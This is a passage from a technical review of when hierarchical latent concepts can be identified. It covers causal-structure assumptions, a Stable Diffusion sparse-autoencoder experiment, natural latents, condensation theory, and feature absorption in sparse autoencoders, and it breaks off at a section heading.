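Researchers can test an assumption directly if it concerns only observed variables. Data can also rule out a model in which four binary variables share a binary parent. The model has nine parameters, while the joint distribution of the children has fifteen free probabilities, so most distributions don't fit it. Researchers can also check the ranks of tables of observed variables, but they need a statistical test because random variation makes almost every sample table look full-rank. Li and colleagues' assumption that past observations are informative about future ones is also at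 least partly testable.

The assumptions about hidden variables are harder to verify. Data alone can't show that a variable assumed to be a pure child has only one parent, because an unknown second parent might have a similar effect. People who write exams and questionnaires can make the assumption plausible because they choose what each question should measure. Even then, two questions with similar wording may share something besides the intended trait. For photographs, nobody knows in advance which concepts exist, let alone which parts of the image belong to each.

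Another common assumption is faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only if the graph implies it, not because effects happen to cancel. For example, lung cancer and bronchitis would look independent among breathless patients if the association created by smoking exactly cancelled the opposite association created by selecting patients who share a symptom. Ni adds that with limited data, even a near-cancellation can mislead the algorithm.

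The theorems of Kong, Chen and colleagues and of Lee and Gu also assume that every combination of values of the latent variables is possible. This rules out using separate variables for the levels of a strict category hierarchy, one of the most familiar kinds. For example, "poodle" and "dog" can't be separate variables, because an animal can't be a poodle without being a dog. A single variable with a state for each breed avoids this problem, but every breed must then be able to occur with every value of the other concepts.

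### Higher concepts as effects of their parts

In the models so far, a higher concept causes the lower ones. Kong, Xie and colleagues reverse the arrows in *Beyond the Black Box* and treat a whole as an effect of its parts:

$$z_{l+1} = g_{l+1}(z_l).$$

The higher concept is a selection variable. The data contain only arrangements of parts for which the concept takes a permitted value, which makes the parts depend on one another, as in explaining away.

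Selection can explain the bicycle's matching wheels from an earlier section. If we choose each wheel independently from the eight sizes and keep only the matching pairs, selection creates the 3 bits of total correlation calculated there. The higher unit only has to record that the wheels match, not their size.

To generate an image, the model samples $z_L$ given a text description, then each lower layer given the one above, and finally the image. The parts must be sampled jointly so that they fit together, which an image generator with enough capacity can do.

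The data don't prove that the arrows point upwards, because a bicycle maker who chose a design first and then built wheels to suit it could produce the same bicycles. Kong, Xie and colleagues prefer the selection model because it needs fewer connections, and they call this preference for the simplest causal model "causal minimality". The principle is reasonable, but it is an assumption about the world beyond what the data show.

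### The four conditions and the sparsity constraint

The theorem concerns continuous visual concepts in images that come with text. It has four conditions.

The informativeness condition requires a smooth, reversible map between the image and the concepts at each level together with independent noise, so the image must contain complete information about every concept. The smoothness condition requires the probability density of each level, given the level above, to have no jumps or corners.

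Sufficient variability requires changes in a whole to affect its parts in enough different ways. For a whole $v$ with $n$ parts $u$, define

$$w(u, v) = \left(\frac{\partial \log p(u \mid v)}{\partial u_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial \log p(u \mid v)}{\partial u_n}\right).$$

There must be $n+1$ values of the whole, $v^{(0)}, \dots, v^{(n)}$, for which the differences $w(u, v^{(k)}) - w(u, v^{(0)})$, with $k = 1, \ldots, n$, are linearly independent. For example, if a bicycle has two parts, a frame size and a wheel size, and the type of bicycle changes only their averages, there must be three types whose averages form a triangle when plotted. If the averages for all types lie on a straight line, frame and wheel sizes always change in the same proportion, and the condition fails.

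Sparse connectivity requires each part to be the only one shared by some set of wholes. For example, a wheel might be the only part that a bicycle and a wheelbarrow share. In an example from Kong, Xie and colleagues, a knight and a horse always appear together, so a model would learn them as one concept.

The true model has to meet all four conditions. A learned model only has to satisfy informativeness and smoothness and reproduce the data, but it must also obey a sparsity constraint. Each learned whole can have at most as many parts as the corresponding true one:

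$$n(\text{parts of } \hat v) \le n(\text{parts of } v).$$

Under these assumptions, the learned units at every level match the true ones up to relabelling and an invertible change of each unit's scale. This result is stronger than the 2023 theorem, which allowed the numbers within a latent variable to be mixed.

### How the proof works from the top down

The proof begins with the text. Changing a word such as "bicycle" changes the distribution of some units in the top layer and leaves the rest alone. Let $c$ be the units that change and $s$ the rest, and write $\hat c$ and $\hat s$ for the corresponding units in the learned model. If we compare the log-densities of the two models under two texts, $t$ and $t_0$, everything that doesn't depend on the text cancels, which leaves

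$$\log p(c \mid t) - \log p(c \mid t_0) = \log \hat p(\hat c \mid t) - \log \hat p(\hat c \mid t_0).$$

The right-hand side doesn't involve $\hat s$, so changing a unit $\hat s_j$ can't change the left-hand side either:

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial}{\partial c_i}\Big(\log p(c \mid t) - \log p(c \mid t_0)\Big)\,\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial \hat s_j} = 0.$$

With sufficient variability, there are enough different texts for this system to have only one solution, in which every $\partial c_i / \partial \hat s_j$ is zero. The true units that respond to the text therefore depend only on the learned units that respond to it.

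There could still be too many of these learned units, some representing irrelevant things. The sparsity constraint prevents this by limiting their number, so $c$ and $\hat c$ contain exactly the same information.

The next step breaks up these groups by comparing words. Suppose "bicycle" affects three units, "wheelbarrow" affects two, and the two words together affect four distinct units. The words must then share one unit, since $3 + 2 - 4 = 1$. A separate result shows that the model can recover the shared part itself, not just its size. Sparse connectivity ensures that enough such comparisons isolate every unit.

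Once the top layer is known, its units take the place of the text for the layer below, and the same argument applies at each level down to the lowest concepts. The theorem doesn't contradict the impossibility result of 2019, because the text is extra information. The guarantee therefore depends on the text mentioning enough different things, and a mistake at the top would affect every level below.

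### The Stable Diffusion experiment

Kong, Xie and colleagues applied these ideas to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the network's activations at each of three noise levels, numbered 899 (noisiest), 500 and 100 (cleanest). Each autoencoder had 5,120 features and could use only ten at a time. They treated the features at the noisiest level as the highest concepts in the hierarchy.

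For 10,000 text descriptions, they recorded which features were among the most active at each level, then connected features across levels using the PC algorithm, a standard method that infers causal links from conditional independences. In one resulting graph, a feature at step 899 covers a cat's whole face, one at step 500 covers the centre of the face, and two at step 100 cover the eyes and the mouth. Strengthening the face feature changed the face's structure and fur pattern, while strengthening the eye feature changed only the eyes.

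They also measured the difference between levels. They calculated the share of pixels that the most active features influenced across 1,000 samples. They then removed the most active feature while generating images for 10,000 descriptions, and compared the results with the originals using LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that is zero for identical images.

| Step | Pixels covered by the top feature | Average for the top ten | LPIPS after removing the top feature |
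|---|---|---|---|
| 899 (noisiest) | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.220 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.020 |
| 100 (cleanest) | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.002 |

Features at noisier steps have larger and more visible effects. But Kong, Xie and colleagues fixed the levels when they chose the steps, and we'd expect much of this pattern whatever the features represent. Heavy noise hides small details, so a feature at step 899 can describe little except large regions. A change at that step also has many more generation steps in which to grow than a change at step 100. Separating these effects from a hierarchy of concepts would require removing random directions of the same strength at each step and checking whether removing the learned features has a larger effect. The areas also provide little evidence for three distinct levels, since the top features at steps 500 and 100 cover almost the same share of the image.

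Kong, Chen and colleagues used a similar idea in 2024. They added a word to the description partway through generation and recorded the latest step at which it still took effect. "Dog" worked only from the start, while "wide eyes" still worked at step 5, so they placed "dog" above "eyes" in the hierarchy. They described the connection between their theory and diffusion models as intuitive, and said the theory gives no direct guarantee for such models.

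In the later work, the experiments also don't closely match the theorem. The sparsity constraint compares the learned graph with the true one, which is unknown, so nobody can check whether a trained model satisfies it. The SAEs limit how many features are active at a time, to ten, whereas the theorem limits how many parts each whole can have. Even with only ten features active at a time, a feature could be connected to hundreds of others across different images.

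The causal links may be unreliable for a similar reason. According to Ni, the PC algorithm assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes, and even then it can't determine the direction of some links. The table of active features leaves out the text, which can be a common cause. A request for a cat makes both the face feature and the eye feature more likely, and the algorithm could link the two for that reason alone. Each SAE also allows only ten active features at a time, so one feature can displace another, which creates a dependence unrelated to concepts.

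Kong, Xie and colleagues tested how much sparsity matters by varying the number of features that the middle SAE could use. In the main comparison, they judged the graphs by eye and found them cluttered when the SAE could use too many features and incomplete when it could use too few. They also scored 100 generated images of pandas for how much the features' regions overlapped and how much of the image those regions covered.

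| Active features allowed | Overlap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.108 ± 0.128 | 26% ± 17% |
| 10 | 0.089 ± 0.079 | 48% ± 13% |
| 100 | 0.235 ± 0.132 | 37% ± 17% |

Ten features gave the best coverage and much less overlap than a hundred. The difference in overlap between four and ten is small compared with the variation. These scores support ten as a practical setting for pandas. However, separate regions don't necessarily correspond to the true concepts, and the scores don't measure whether the links between levels are correct.

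The practical tests are stronger evidence that the features are useful. When Kong, Xie and colleagues added a tabby pattern to images of cats, the edited images' similarity to the originals was 0.93 with their method and 0.83 with an SAE that ignored the levels. The scores were 0.91 and 0.83 for adding mountains to a landscape, but the gap was much smaller for replacing a rock with a tree stump, at 0.96 and 0.95. Choosing the right step for an edit therefore seems to help, but it could help even if the graph between the steps were wrong.

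They also suppressed features related to nudity. On a benchmark of prompts designed to provoke such images, the average detection rate fell from 88.1% to 1.05%, with little effect on ordinary images. An existing method, MACE, has a lower rate of 0.70% in their own table, although they describe their results as the best on every benchmark. The features evidently have the predicted effect on the output, so they are interpretable in one of the senses given at the start of this report. Identifiability would also require that no equally good model divides the same images into different concepts, and suppressing features in a single model can't show that.

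## Conditions under which different learners share the same concepts

Identifiability compares models within one class, such as hierarchies in which every latent variable has pure children. But two learners might use models from different classes. One might explain a patient's symptoms with diseases and smoking, and the other with quantities that have no medical names, while both predict the symptoms equally well. When can we translate the first learner's concepts into the second's without knowing the second learner's model in advance?

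*Natural Latents* (2025), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives conditions that guarantee one learner's concepts can be translated into another's. They point out that in practice people seem to share many concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word could plausibly refer to.

### Agreement, mediation and redundancy

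Call the learners Alice and Bob, their models $M^A$ and $M^B$, and their latent variables $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$, each of which may be a single unit or a whole layer. Both learners must make the same predictions about two observations, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$p(x_1, x_2 \mid M^A) = p(x_1, x_2 \mid M^B).$$

Each learner's latent variables must also account for all the dependence between the observations. This is the mediation condition:

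$$p(x_1, x_2 \mid \Lambda^i, M^i) = p(x_1 \mid \Lambda^i, M^i)\,p(x_2 \mid \Lambda^i, M^i), \qquad i = A, B.$$

Mediation is the condition that defines a factorised layer, with $\Lambda^i$ as the layer above and $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the units, so a stack of factorised layers satisfies mediation at every level by construction. The observations $x_1$ and $x_2$ can also be large groups of variables, such as the two halves of a photograph.

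The other condition is redundancy. Each observation alone must be enough to determine the latent variable:

$$\Lambda = f_1(x_1) = f_2(x_2).$$

In the approximate version, the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains given any one observation, $H(\Lambda \mid x_j)$, must be at most a small number $\epsilon$. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

For example, suppose a bicycle's two wheels are always the same size, but each has its own scratches. We can learn the size from either wheel, and once we know it, the scratches on one wheel don't help us predict those on the other. The size is therefore an exact natural latent.

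The latent variables in a layered model need not be redundant. In the chest clinic example, smoking mediates between lung cancer and bronchitis, but we learn little about whether a patient smokes from knowing whether they have either disease alone. Smoking has 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.97 bits remain once we know whether the patient has lung cancer, and 0.93 once we know whether they have bronchitis. This is why in the first section we could replace smoking with an invented condition that explained the two diseases just as well.

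### Why a natural latent can be translated

If Alice's latent variable is natural, Bob's latent variables determine it. Roughly speaking, anything that both observations reveal is something they share, and everything they share has to pass through Bob's latent variables. *Natural Latents* proves this with diagrams, but a short calculation with entropies also works. Knowing $x_1$ as well as $\Lambda^B$ can't leave more uncertainty about $\Lambda^A$ than knowing $x_1$ alone, so

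$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le I(\Lambda^A; x_1 \mid \Lambda^B) + H(\Lambda^A \mid x_1).$$

Also, $\Lambda^A$ can't tell us more about $x_1$ than $x_2$ does, except through the part of $\Lambda^A$ that $x_2$ fails to reveal:

$$I(\Lambda^A; x_1 \mid \Lambda^B) \le I(x_1; x_2 \mid \Lambda^B) + H(\Lambda^A \mid x_2).$$

Combining the two gives

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le I(x_1; x_2 \mid \Lambda^B) + H(\Lambda^A \mid x_1) + H(\Lambda^A \mid x_2).$$

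The first term on the right is zero if Bob's latent variables satisfy mediation, and the other two are zero if Alice's latent variable satisfies redundancy. If both conditions hold, the left-hand side is also zero, so $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$. If they hold only approximately, the errors add up, but as long as the total is small, $\Lambda^B$ still nearly determines $\Lambda^A$.

Conversely, without further restrictions on Bob, only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use $x_1$ itself as his latent variable, just as a copy of the first unit could serve as the parent in the second section. For the guarantee to hold whatever latent variable Bob uses, $x_1$ must therefore determine Alice's latent variable, and by the same argument so must $x_2$.

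A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains it. It's also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other variable that each observation reveals on its own. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect many learners to arrive at natural latents. A system that can pass on only limited information should favour the smallest mediator, and one that can't rely on any single input should favour what several inputs each reveal. This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that a penalty on information favours a shared parent over a copy, but the theorem doesn't prove that training behaves this way.

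The guarantee also doesn't cover learners that lack a mediating latent variable. Suppose Bob uses the selection variable from the last section, which records only that the two wheels match. The wheels' sizes are still dependent given that variable, so mediation fails. The theorem likewise doesn't apply to a learner that predicts one wheel directly from the other, without any latent variable.

### Two units that agree 90% of the time

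An exact natural latent requires a fact that can be determined from either observation alone, and the observations must be independent given that fact. The two binary units from earlier sections have no such fact, because all four combinations of their values occur. The table shows how far each candidate falls short, in bits.

| Latent variable | Dependence left between the units | Uncertainty given the first unit | Uncertainty given the second unit |
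|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of the first unit | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Shared parent | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

The shared parent satisfies mediation exactly, but knowing one unit leaves 0.298 of the parent's 1 bit uncertain. If Alice uses the shared parent and Bob uses a copy of the first unit, Bob's latent variable therefore leaves 0.298 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Even if both learners have identical models and use the shared parent, and each infers its value by drawing from the posterior, one learner's value leaves 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the other's.

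With more children, redundancy nearly holds. Suppose the parent has many children that each copy it with probability 0.947, and the two observations are separate groups of these children. The middle column below shows how much uncertainty about the parent remains after observing one group. The last column shows the same for children that copy their parent with probability 0.887, which is the probability that a parent copies the grandparent in the earlier four-unit example.

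| Children in each group | Copied with probability 0.947 | Copied with probability 0.887 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.298 | 0.508 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.059 |

With five children in each group, any latent variable that mediates between the groups must determine the parent to within 0.016 bits. Grouping the children matters because, if we count every child as a separate observation, each one leaves 0.298 bits of uncertainty about the parent, however many children there are.

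### Which units should be stable

We should therefore expect different learners to share a unit if many separate parts of the data each clearly reveal it. *Natural Latents* gives as examples the colour of a bicycle, which almost any small patch of the picture shows, and the temperature of a gas, which we can measure in any sizeable portion of it. In the personality questionnaire, about ten statements measured each trait, so half of them could give a reasonable estimate of it.

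Units near the top of a hierarchy aren't automatically more stable. The grandparent in the four-unit example has only two children. Adding more units at the bottom would reduce uncertainty about those two children, but even knowing one of them perfectly leaves 0.508 bits of uncertainty about the grandparent. The grandparent needs more children of its own to become stable. In a narrow stack, where each upper unit has only a few noisy children, different learners could therefore end up with different top layers even if they all fit the data equally well.

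Continuous quantities are harder to share exactly. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether most flips in the first came up heads, so every mediator between the batches, including the bias, nearly determines the first batch's majority.

But the majority isn't a mediator. Once we know it, the two batches still share almost 3 bits of information, because they also reveal how strongly the coin is biased. The bias is a mediator, but it isn't exactly redundant, since after 1,000 flips another 1,000 still add about half a bit of information about it. Two learners can agree closely on the value of such a quantity without agreeing exactly. *Natural Latents* must mean this looser agreement when it lists the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent.

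The theorem also does not constrain the individual units within a latent variable. If two wheels share both a size and a colour, the natural latent is the pair of size and colour. Bob could number all the combinations in any order and use that number as his latent variable. It would determine Alice's latent variable without representing size and colour separately.

### A correction to the approximate theory

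Wentworth and Lorell have also studied a weaker form of redundancy. It requires only that once we know one observation, the other adds little information about the latent variable, not that each observation determines the variable by itself. The shared parent comes closer to meeting this condition than the stricter one. Once we know the first unit, the second adds 0.171 bits of information about the parent, whereas the error under the stricter condition was 0.298.

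They had published a proof that whenever an approximate natural latent of this weaker kind exists, one that approximately satisfies the stricter condition also exists, but the proof relied on a result that turned out to be wrong. Lorell's numerical tests then showed that their most general proposed replacement for that result was also false, though they proved a version that covers the redundancy conditions. A search for counterexamples to the original claim found none, and in every case examined, the error under the stricter condition was at most about twice the error under the weaker one. The claim may well be true, but they still described the full proof as unfinished in their last updates.

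The bound derived above doesn't depend on it. What remains uncertain is how often latent variables that meet the stricter condition exist.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, also from 2025, addresses the problem of separating size from colour. It starts from a list of given variables, which both learners already recognise. Each latent variable $y_S$ has a scope $S$, the set of given variables it helps to determine. The latent variables whose scope includes a given variable $x_i$ must together determine $x_i$ completely.

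Abram Demski's essay *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with an information desk that keeps its answers in notebooks. Each notebook has labels for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one relevant label. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible.

In the version with probabilities, the cost of asking about a set $Q$ of given variables is

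$$\text{cost}(Q) = \sum_{S \cap Q \ne \varnothing} H\left(y_S \mid y_T \text{ for all } T \supsetneq S\right).$$

The sum runs over every latent variable whose scope overlaps with the question. Each one contributes only the information it adds to those with wider scopes, because the clerk will have fetched those already. The sum can never be less than $H(x_Q)$, the joint entropy of the variables in the question. If it equals that entropy for every question, the condensation is perfect.

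Ordinary compression minimises the total amount of information stored, so it can mix all the information together. Condensation also has to limit how much stored information is needed to answer a small question, which favours separate pieces that are each relevant to only some questions.

### A bicycle with three parts

Suppose the given variables are a bicycle's front wheel, rear wheel and frame. All three share one of four equally common colours, which takes 2 bits. The wheels also share one of eight sizes, which takes 3 bits, and each part is either scratched or not, which takes 1 bit per part. All these facts are independent. The table compares several ways of organising them.

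| Organisation | Frame only | Both wheels | Whole bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible cost | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Colour for all three parts, size for the wheels, scratches separate | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| A separate full description of each part | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| One latent variable for everything | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| As in the second row, but with size assigned to all three parts | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Separate descriptions repeat the colour and the size. A single latent variable is efficient for the whole bicycle, but a question about the frame then takes 8 bits instead of 3. Assigning the size to too many parts also increases the number of bits needed for questions about the frame. Only the organisation in the second row uses the minimum number of bits for every question, including those not shown here.

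A condensation can be perfect only if it meets two conditions, which resemble those for natural latents. First, each given variable in a latent variable's scope must be enough on its own to determine that latent variable, just as either wheel determines the size. Second, the latent variables must be independent of each other, except for dependence explained by latent variables with wider scopes.

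Natural latents and condensation are closely related mathematically. A natural latent gives a condensation with one shared latent variable and a separate remainder for each observation. Conversely, we can start with a perfect condensation, choose a set of the given variables, and bundle together all the latent variables that contribute to more than one of them. The bundle then mediates between the chosen variables. For the two wheels, it consists of size and colour. For the front wheel and the frame, it consists of colour alone. If we add the rear wheel to that pair, the bundle also includes size, because size contributes to both wheels.

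### What the objectivity theorem guarantees

If Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same given variables, then for every scope, Alice's latent variables with that scope or a wider one jointly determine Bob's corresponding set, and vice versa. For example, if the given variables describe a vehicle's wheels and frame, Alice and Bob agree on what the wheels share with each other and on what the wheels share with the frame.

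This agreement is cumulative, so it doesn't always fix each latent variable separately. Alice might store the colour and the size. Bob could store the colour and, for the wheels, the sum of the colour's number and the size's number, starting again from zero after seven. Bob's number reveals the size only when combined with the colour. It also takes 3 bits, and either wheel determines it, so his condensation is as perfect as hers. The theorem guarantees that the learners' colour variables match and that their pairs of variables contain the same information, but not that both learners have a latent variable for size.

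The objectivity theorem (Theorem 6.8 in Eisenstat's paper) extends the result to imperfect condensations. To recover one of Alice's latent variables, we may need a somewhat larger collection of Bob's, because information can leak into latent variables with similar scopes. The theorem bounds the remaining uncertainty by adding up two kinds of error. One is how poorly the given variables reveal the latent variables, and the other is how far the latent variables are from having the required independences.

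### Scope instead of layers

A stack of layers orders latent variables by their distance from the data, whereas condensation orders them by their scope, the set of given variables they contribute to. For example, wheel size is below colour because its scope lies inside colour's scope. Two latent variables with separate scopes have no order relative to each other, so there may be no meaningful way to number the levels.

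In a strict stack, the data depend only on $z_1$, so $z_1$ has to contain the colour even if a higher layer also represents it. In condensation, the colour can contribute directly to all three parts, so it needs to be stored only once. This makes condensation more like a hierarchy with skip connections.

A concept can also have a wide scope without being more abstract. Colour is at the top here because every part has it, but few people would call it a more abstract concept than size. Likewise, the Stable Diffusion features that affected more of the image at noisier steps are not necessarily more abstract.

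### The choice of given variables

Both theories guarantee agreement only between learners who have already divided the world into the same variables, because the concepts they find depend partly on those variables. If the bicycle example had no frame, colour and size would both apply to exactly the two wheels, and the theory would combine them into a single latent variable of 5 bits.

Demski accepts part of this objection. In *Condensation*, he suggests treating the given variables as questions we care about rather than raw observations, because dividing observations into variables already imposes a set of concepts. On this reading, learners who want to answer the same questions will share further concepts. That's a substantial result, but it doesn't show that the data alone determine the right concepts. According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks of the shared concepts as common ground between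 learners and doubts that there is one universally correct way to represent the world.

### Whether good condensations exist

Perfect condensations are rare, and the two units that agree in 90% of cases don't have one. With the shared parent, a question about either unit takes 0.298 bits more than necessary, and a question about both takes 0.127 bits more. With a copy of the first unit, a question about the second takes 0.469 bits more than necessary. Reducing the excess for one question increases it for another.

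*Condensation* adds that some data don't have even an approximately perfect condensation, because the information that three variables have in common can be negative. An example is two fair coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they differ. The three variables depend on one another, but any two are independent, so no shared latent variable can be recovered from each of them. If we store them separately, retrieving all three takes 3 bits, although two determine the third and the joint entropy is 2 bits.

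Eisenstat has since proposed a less demanding version, called almost perfect condensation. It requires any sufficiently large number of the given variables in a scope to determine the latent variable together, whereas the original requires each one to do so alone. The parent with many noisy children can meet this condition, since any five children leave only 0.008 bits of uncertainty about the parent. He expects two almost perfect condensations to match one to one if their latent variables have clearly different scopes. Otherwise, a few latent variables in one condensation would determine each latent variable in the other.

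Scopes often aren't clearly different. In a picture of a tree, one latent variable might represent the tree's overall shape and another the shape of a branch. We want to recover the overall shape from a part of the picture that leaves out the branch. If the branch makes up much of the tree, this may be impossible, and two learners could divide the information between the two variables differently. Eisenstat has outlined the argument for these results but has not yet published full statements and proofs, and he says the theory still needs less artificial examples.

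### Costs that the theory leaves out

Condensation counts how much information we have to retrieve but not how much computation it takes to use that information. *Condensation* raises this as an objection to using condensation as a model of thinking. A real learner might prefer a long description that it can read quickly to a short one that takes hours to decode.

Demski also finds the retrieval rules artificial. The results depend on asking several questions at once and on fetching every latent variable relevant to any of them. If the clerk could choose notebooks more cleverly, the best arrangement might be to compress the answer to each combination of questions separately and fetch only that answer. Shared concepts would then not make retrieval more efficient, and the theory would need a penalty for storage to make them useful again. He suggests studying the trade-off between retrieval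 and storage, but the essay contains no agreement theorem for that version.

The theory provides a way to score a proposed set of latent variables and scopes, but no algorithm for finding a good one. With $n$ given variables there are $2^n - 1$ possible scopes, which is 7 for the bicycle's three parts but about $10^{15}$ for fifty variables. Any practical method can consider only a small fraction of them.

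### Early experiments with trained networks

*Condensation* suggests applying the theory to the activations of neural networks, or designing new networks whose structure resembles a condensation. A researcher tried a related idea in informal experiments published in 2026, using the words in short passages as the given variables and features of a network's activations as candidate latent variables.

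The experiments compared features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), principal component analysis (PCA) and random directions. PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most. Each feature became an on/off variable, and its scope was the set of word positions it correlated with. The score measured how much these features reduced the resources needed to answer questions, compared with storing every word separately.

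On artificial data with seven planted features arranged in a tree, the SAE achieved 86% of the improvement that the true features would have given, well ahead of the other methods. It also beat them, by smaller margins, on the openings of children's stories, both in a small network and in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. One of its features responded to the phrase "once upon a time there was a", and so carried information about every word in it.

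PCA instead scored better than the SAE when the task was to recognise that the last word repeated the first, which could be any of fifty words. The SAE used a separate feature for each of a few words, while each PCA feature divided all fifty into two broad groups. A few broad divisions carry more information about which of the fifty words appeared than a few single-word features do. A good score therefore depends on whether a method's features have the same form as the shared information, and it doesn't show that people would find those features easier to interpret.

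On random passages from the web, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing the words separately. The passages may still have contained shared concepts. Such passages can start anywhere in a sentence, so the third word of one has little in common with the third word of another. Word positions were therefore probably a poor choice of given variables.

The experiments also didn't test the objectivity theorem's main prediction. Testing it would require finding two representations that both score well, for example from SAEs trained with different random starting points, and checking whether they contain the same information at the same scopes.

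## Hierarchies built over the internal features of trained networks

The SAE in those experiments had no level above its features. An SAE produces an unordered list of features, with no recorded connection between a feature for poodles and a feature for dogs. Researchers have tried several ways of adding a hierarchy. The data here are activation vectors, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes at one of its layers. A language model computes one vector per layer for every token (a word or part of a word).

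### A sparse autoencoder is a single layer

For an activation vector $x$, an SAE computes

$$z_1 = \phi(Wx + c), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_j z_{1,j}\, d_j.$$

The encoder ($W$ and $c$) calculates how active each feature is. The function $\phi$ removes negative values and leaves most features at exactly zero. Each feature has a decoder direction $d_j$ of length 1, and the SAE reconstructs $x$ by adding up the directions of the active features, each weighted by its feature's activity. One of the SAEs described below has 24,576 features, of which as few as 32 are active on any token.

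The original training objective minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_{1,j}.$$

The sum penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ most active features for each vector (TopK), or an average of $k$ over a batch of vectors (BatchTopK).

We can also read this loss as a probability model, as Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) do in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. Suppose the activation vector is the reconstruction plus Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$, and each feature's activity has an exponential prior:

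$$p(z_1) = \prod_j \lambda' e^{-\lambda' z_{1,j}}.$$

Then the negative logarithm of the posterior is

$$-\log p(z_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{2s^2}\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda' \sum_j z_{1,j} + \text{constant}.$$

Multiplying by $2s^2$ gives the SAE's loss, with $\lambda = 2s^2\lambda'$. Training therefore looks for the most probable activities under this prior, and the encoder estimates them in one step. Mencattini and colleagues use this argument to show that an SAE for images treats neighbouring patches as independent. But the penalty is also a sum over features, so by the same argument the SAE treats the features within one vector as independent. A plain SAE is thus a layered model with only a factorised top layer ($L=1$).

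If TopK requires exactly 32 features to be active, one feature being active makes every other feature a little less likely to be active. This effect is the same for all pairs, so TopK still can't represent that "dog" and "poodle" tend to be active together.

The probabilistic reading has limits. *Representation Learning* (2012) notes that the same training criterion is compatible with other Bayesian interpretations. The exponential prior also describes the features' activity poorly, even one feature at a time, because an exponential distribution almost never produces an exact zero, whereas nearly all of an SAE's activities are zero.

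### How sparsity produces splitting and absorption

Suppose a network represents female words with a direction $g$ and adds a second direction $l$ for the name "Lily". Both have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation vector is $g$ for a word such as "she" and $g + l$ for "Lily". An SAE can reconstruct both words perfectly in two ways:

| Dictionary | Active on "she" | Active on "Lily" |
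|---|---|---|
| $g$ and $l$ | $g$ | $g$ and $l$ |
| $g$ and $(g+l)/\sqrt2$ | $g$ | $(g+l)/\sqrt2$ only |

With the first dictionary, the penalty on "Lily" is $2\lambda$. With the second it is $1.41\lambda$, and one feature is active instead of two. The second dictionary therefore has a lower penalty for any positive $\lambda$. An ordinary encoder can implement it by having the general feature measure $g - l$, which is 1 for "she" and 0 for "Lily".

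This is feature absorption. The general feature now stands for "female words except Lily", because the specific feature activates on "Lily" in its place. The specific feature's direction also contains the general meaning, so no information is lost, but anyone who uses the general feature to find female words will miss "Lily".

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports this case in a small network trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature was no longer active on "Lily" or "Sue", and each name had its own feature.

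Feature splitting is the complete version of the same process. Suppose an SAE has separate features for full stops, commas and question marks, and each feature's direction includes the general direction for punctuation. If these features cover every punctuation mark, a general punctuation feature would never need to be active, so it can disappear from the dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the network might still use the general concept of punctuation.

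Absorption also removes the evidence that a higher layer would need. Suppose 20% of tokens are female words and a quarter of those are "Lily". The table shows the result of recording only whether each feature is on.

| | General feature on | "Lily" feature on | Both on | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before absorption | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0.124 bits |
| After absorption | 15% | 5% | 0% | 0.012 bits |

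Before absorption, "Lily" never occurs without the general feature, and a layer above could save 0.124 bits per token by modelling this. Absorption, a case of the recoding described in the second section, reduces this possible saving to a tenth. Fitting a second layer to the activities of a finished SAE may therefore fail to recover a hierarchy that the network uses.

The penalty can also favour general features over specific ones, if several special cases occur at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family of concepts such as apple, banana and pear, in which each child's direction is a shared parent direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. They charge $\lambda$ for each active feature. If $k$ children are present, using a feature for each costs $\lambda k$ with no error, and using only the parent costs $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is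 cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha = 1$, the threshold is 2 with two children present and 1.25 with five. With only one child present, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss. This may favour specific features for names, since a token is usually just one name, and general features where a vector describes several related things. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues call this collapse into the parent "absorption", nearly the opposite of the term's usual meaning.

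TopK SAEs trained on artificial data switched strategy close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionary kept a parent feature along with features for what was specific to each child. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also added family directions to the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Adding the parent direction made the model more likely to predict the parent category, but adding a child direction had the same median effect, so the experiment gave no sign that the parent had a special role.

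### Meta-SAEs decompose the directions

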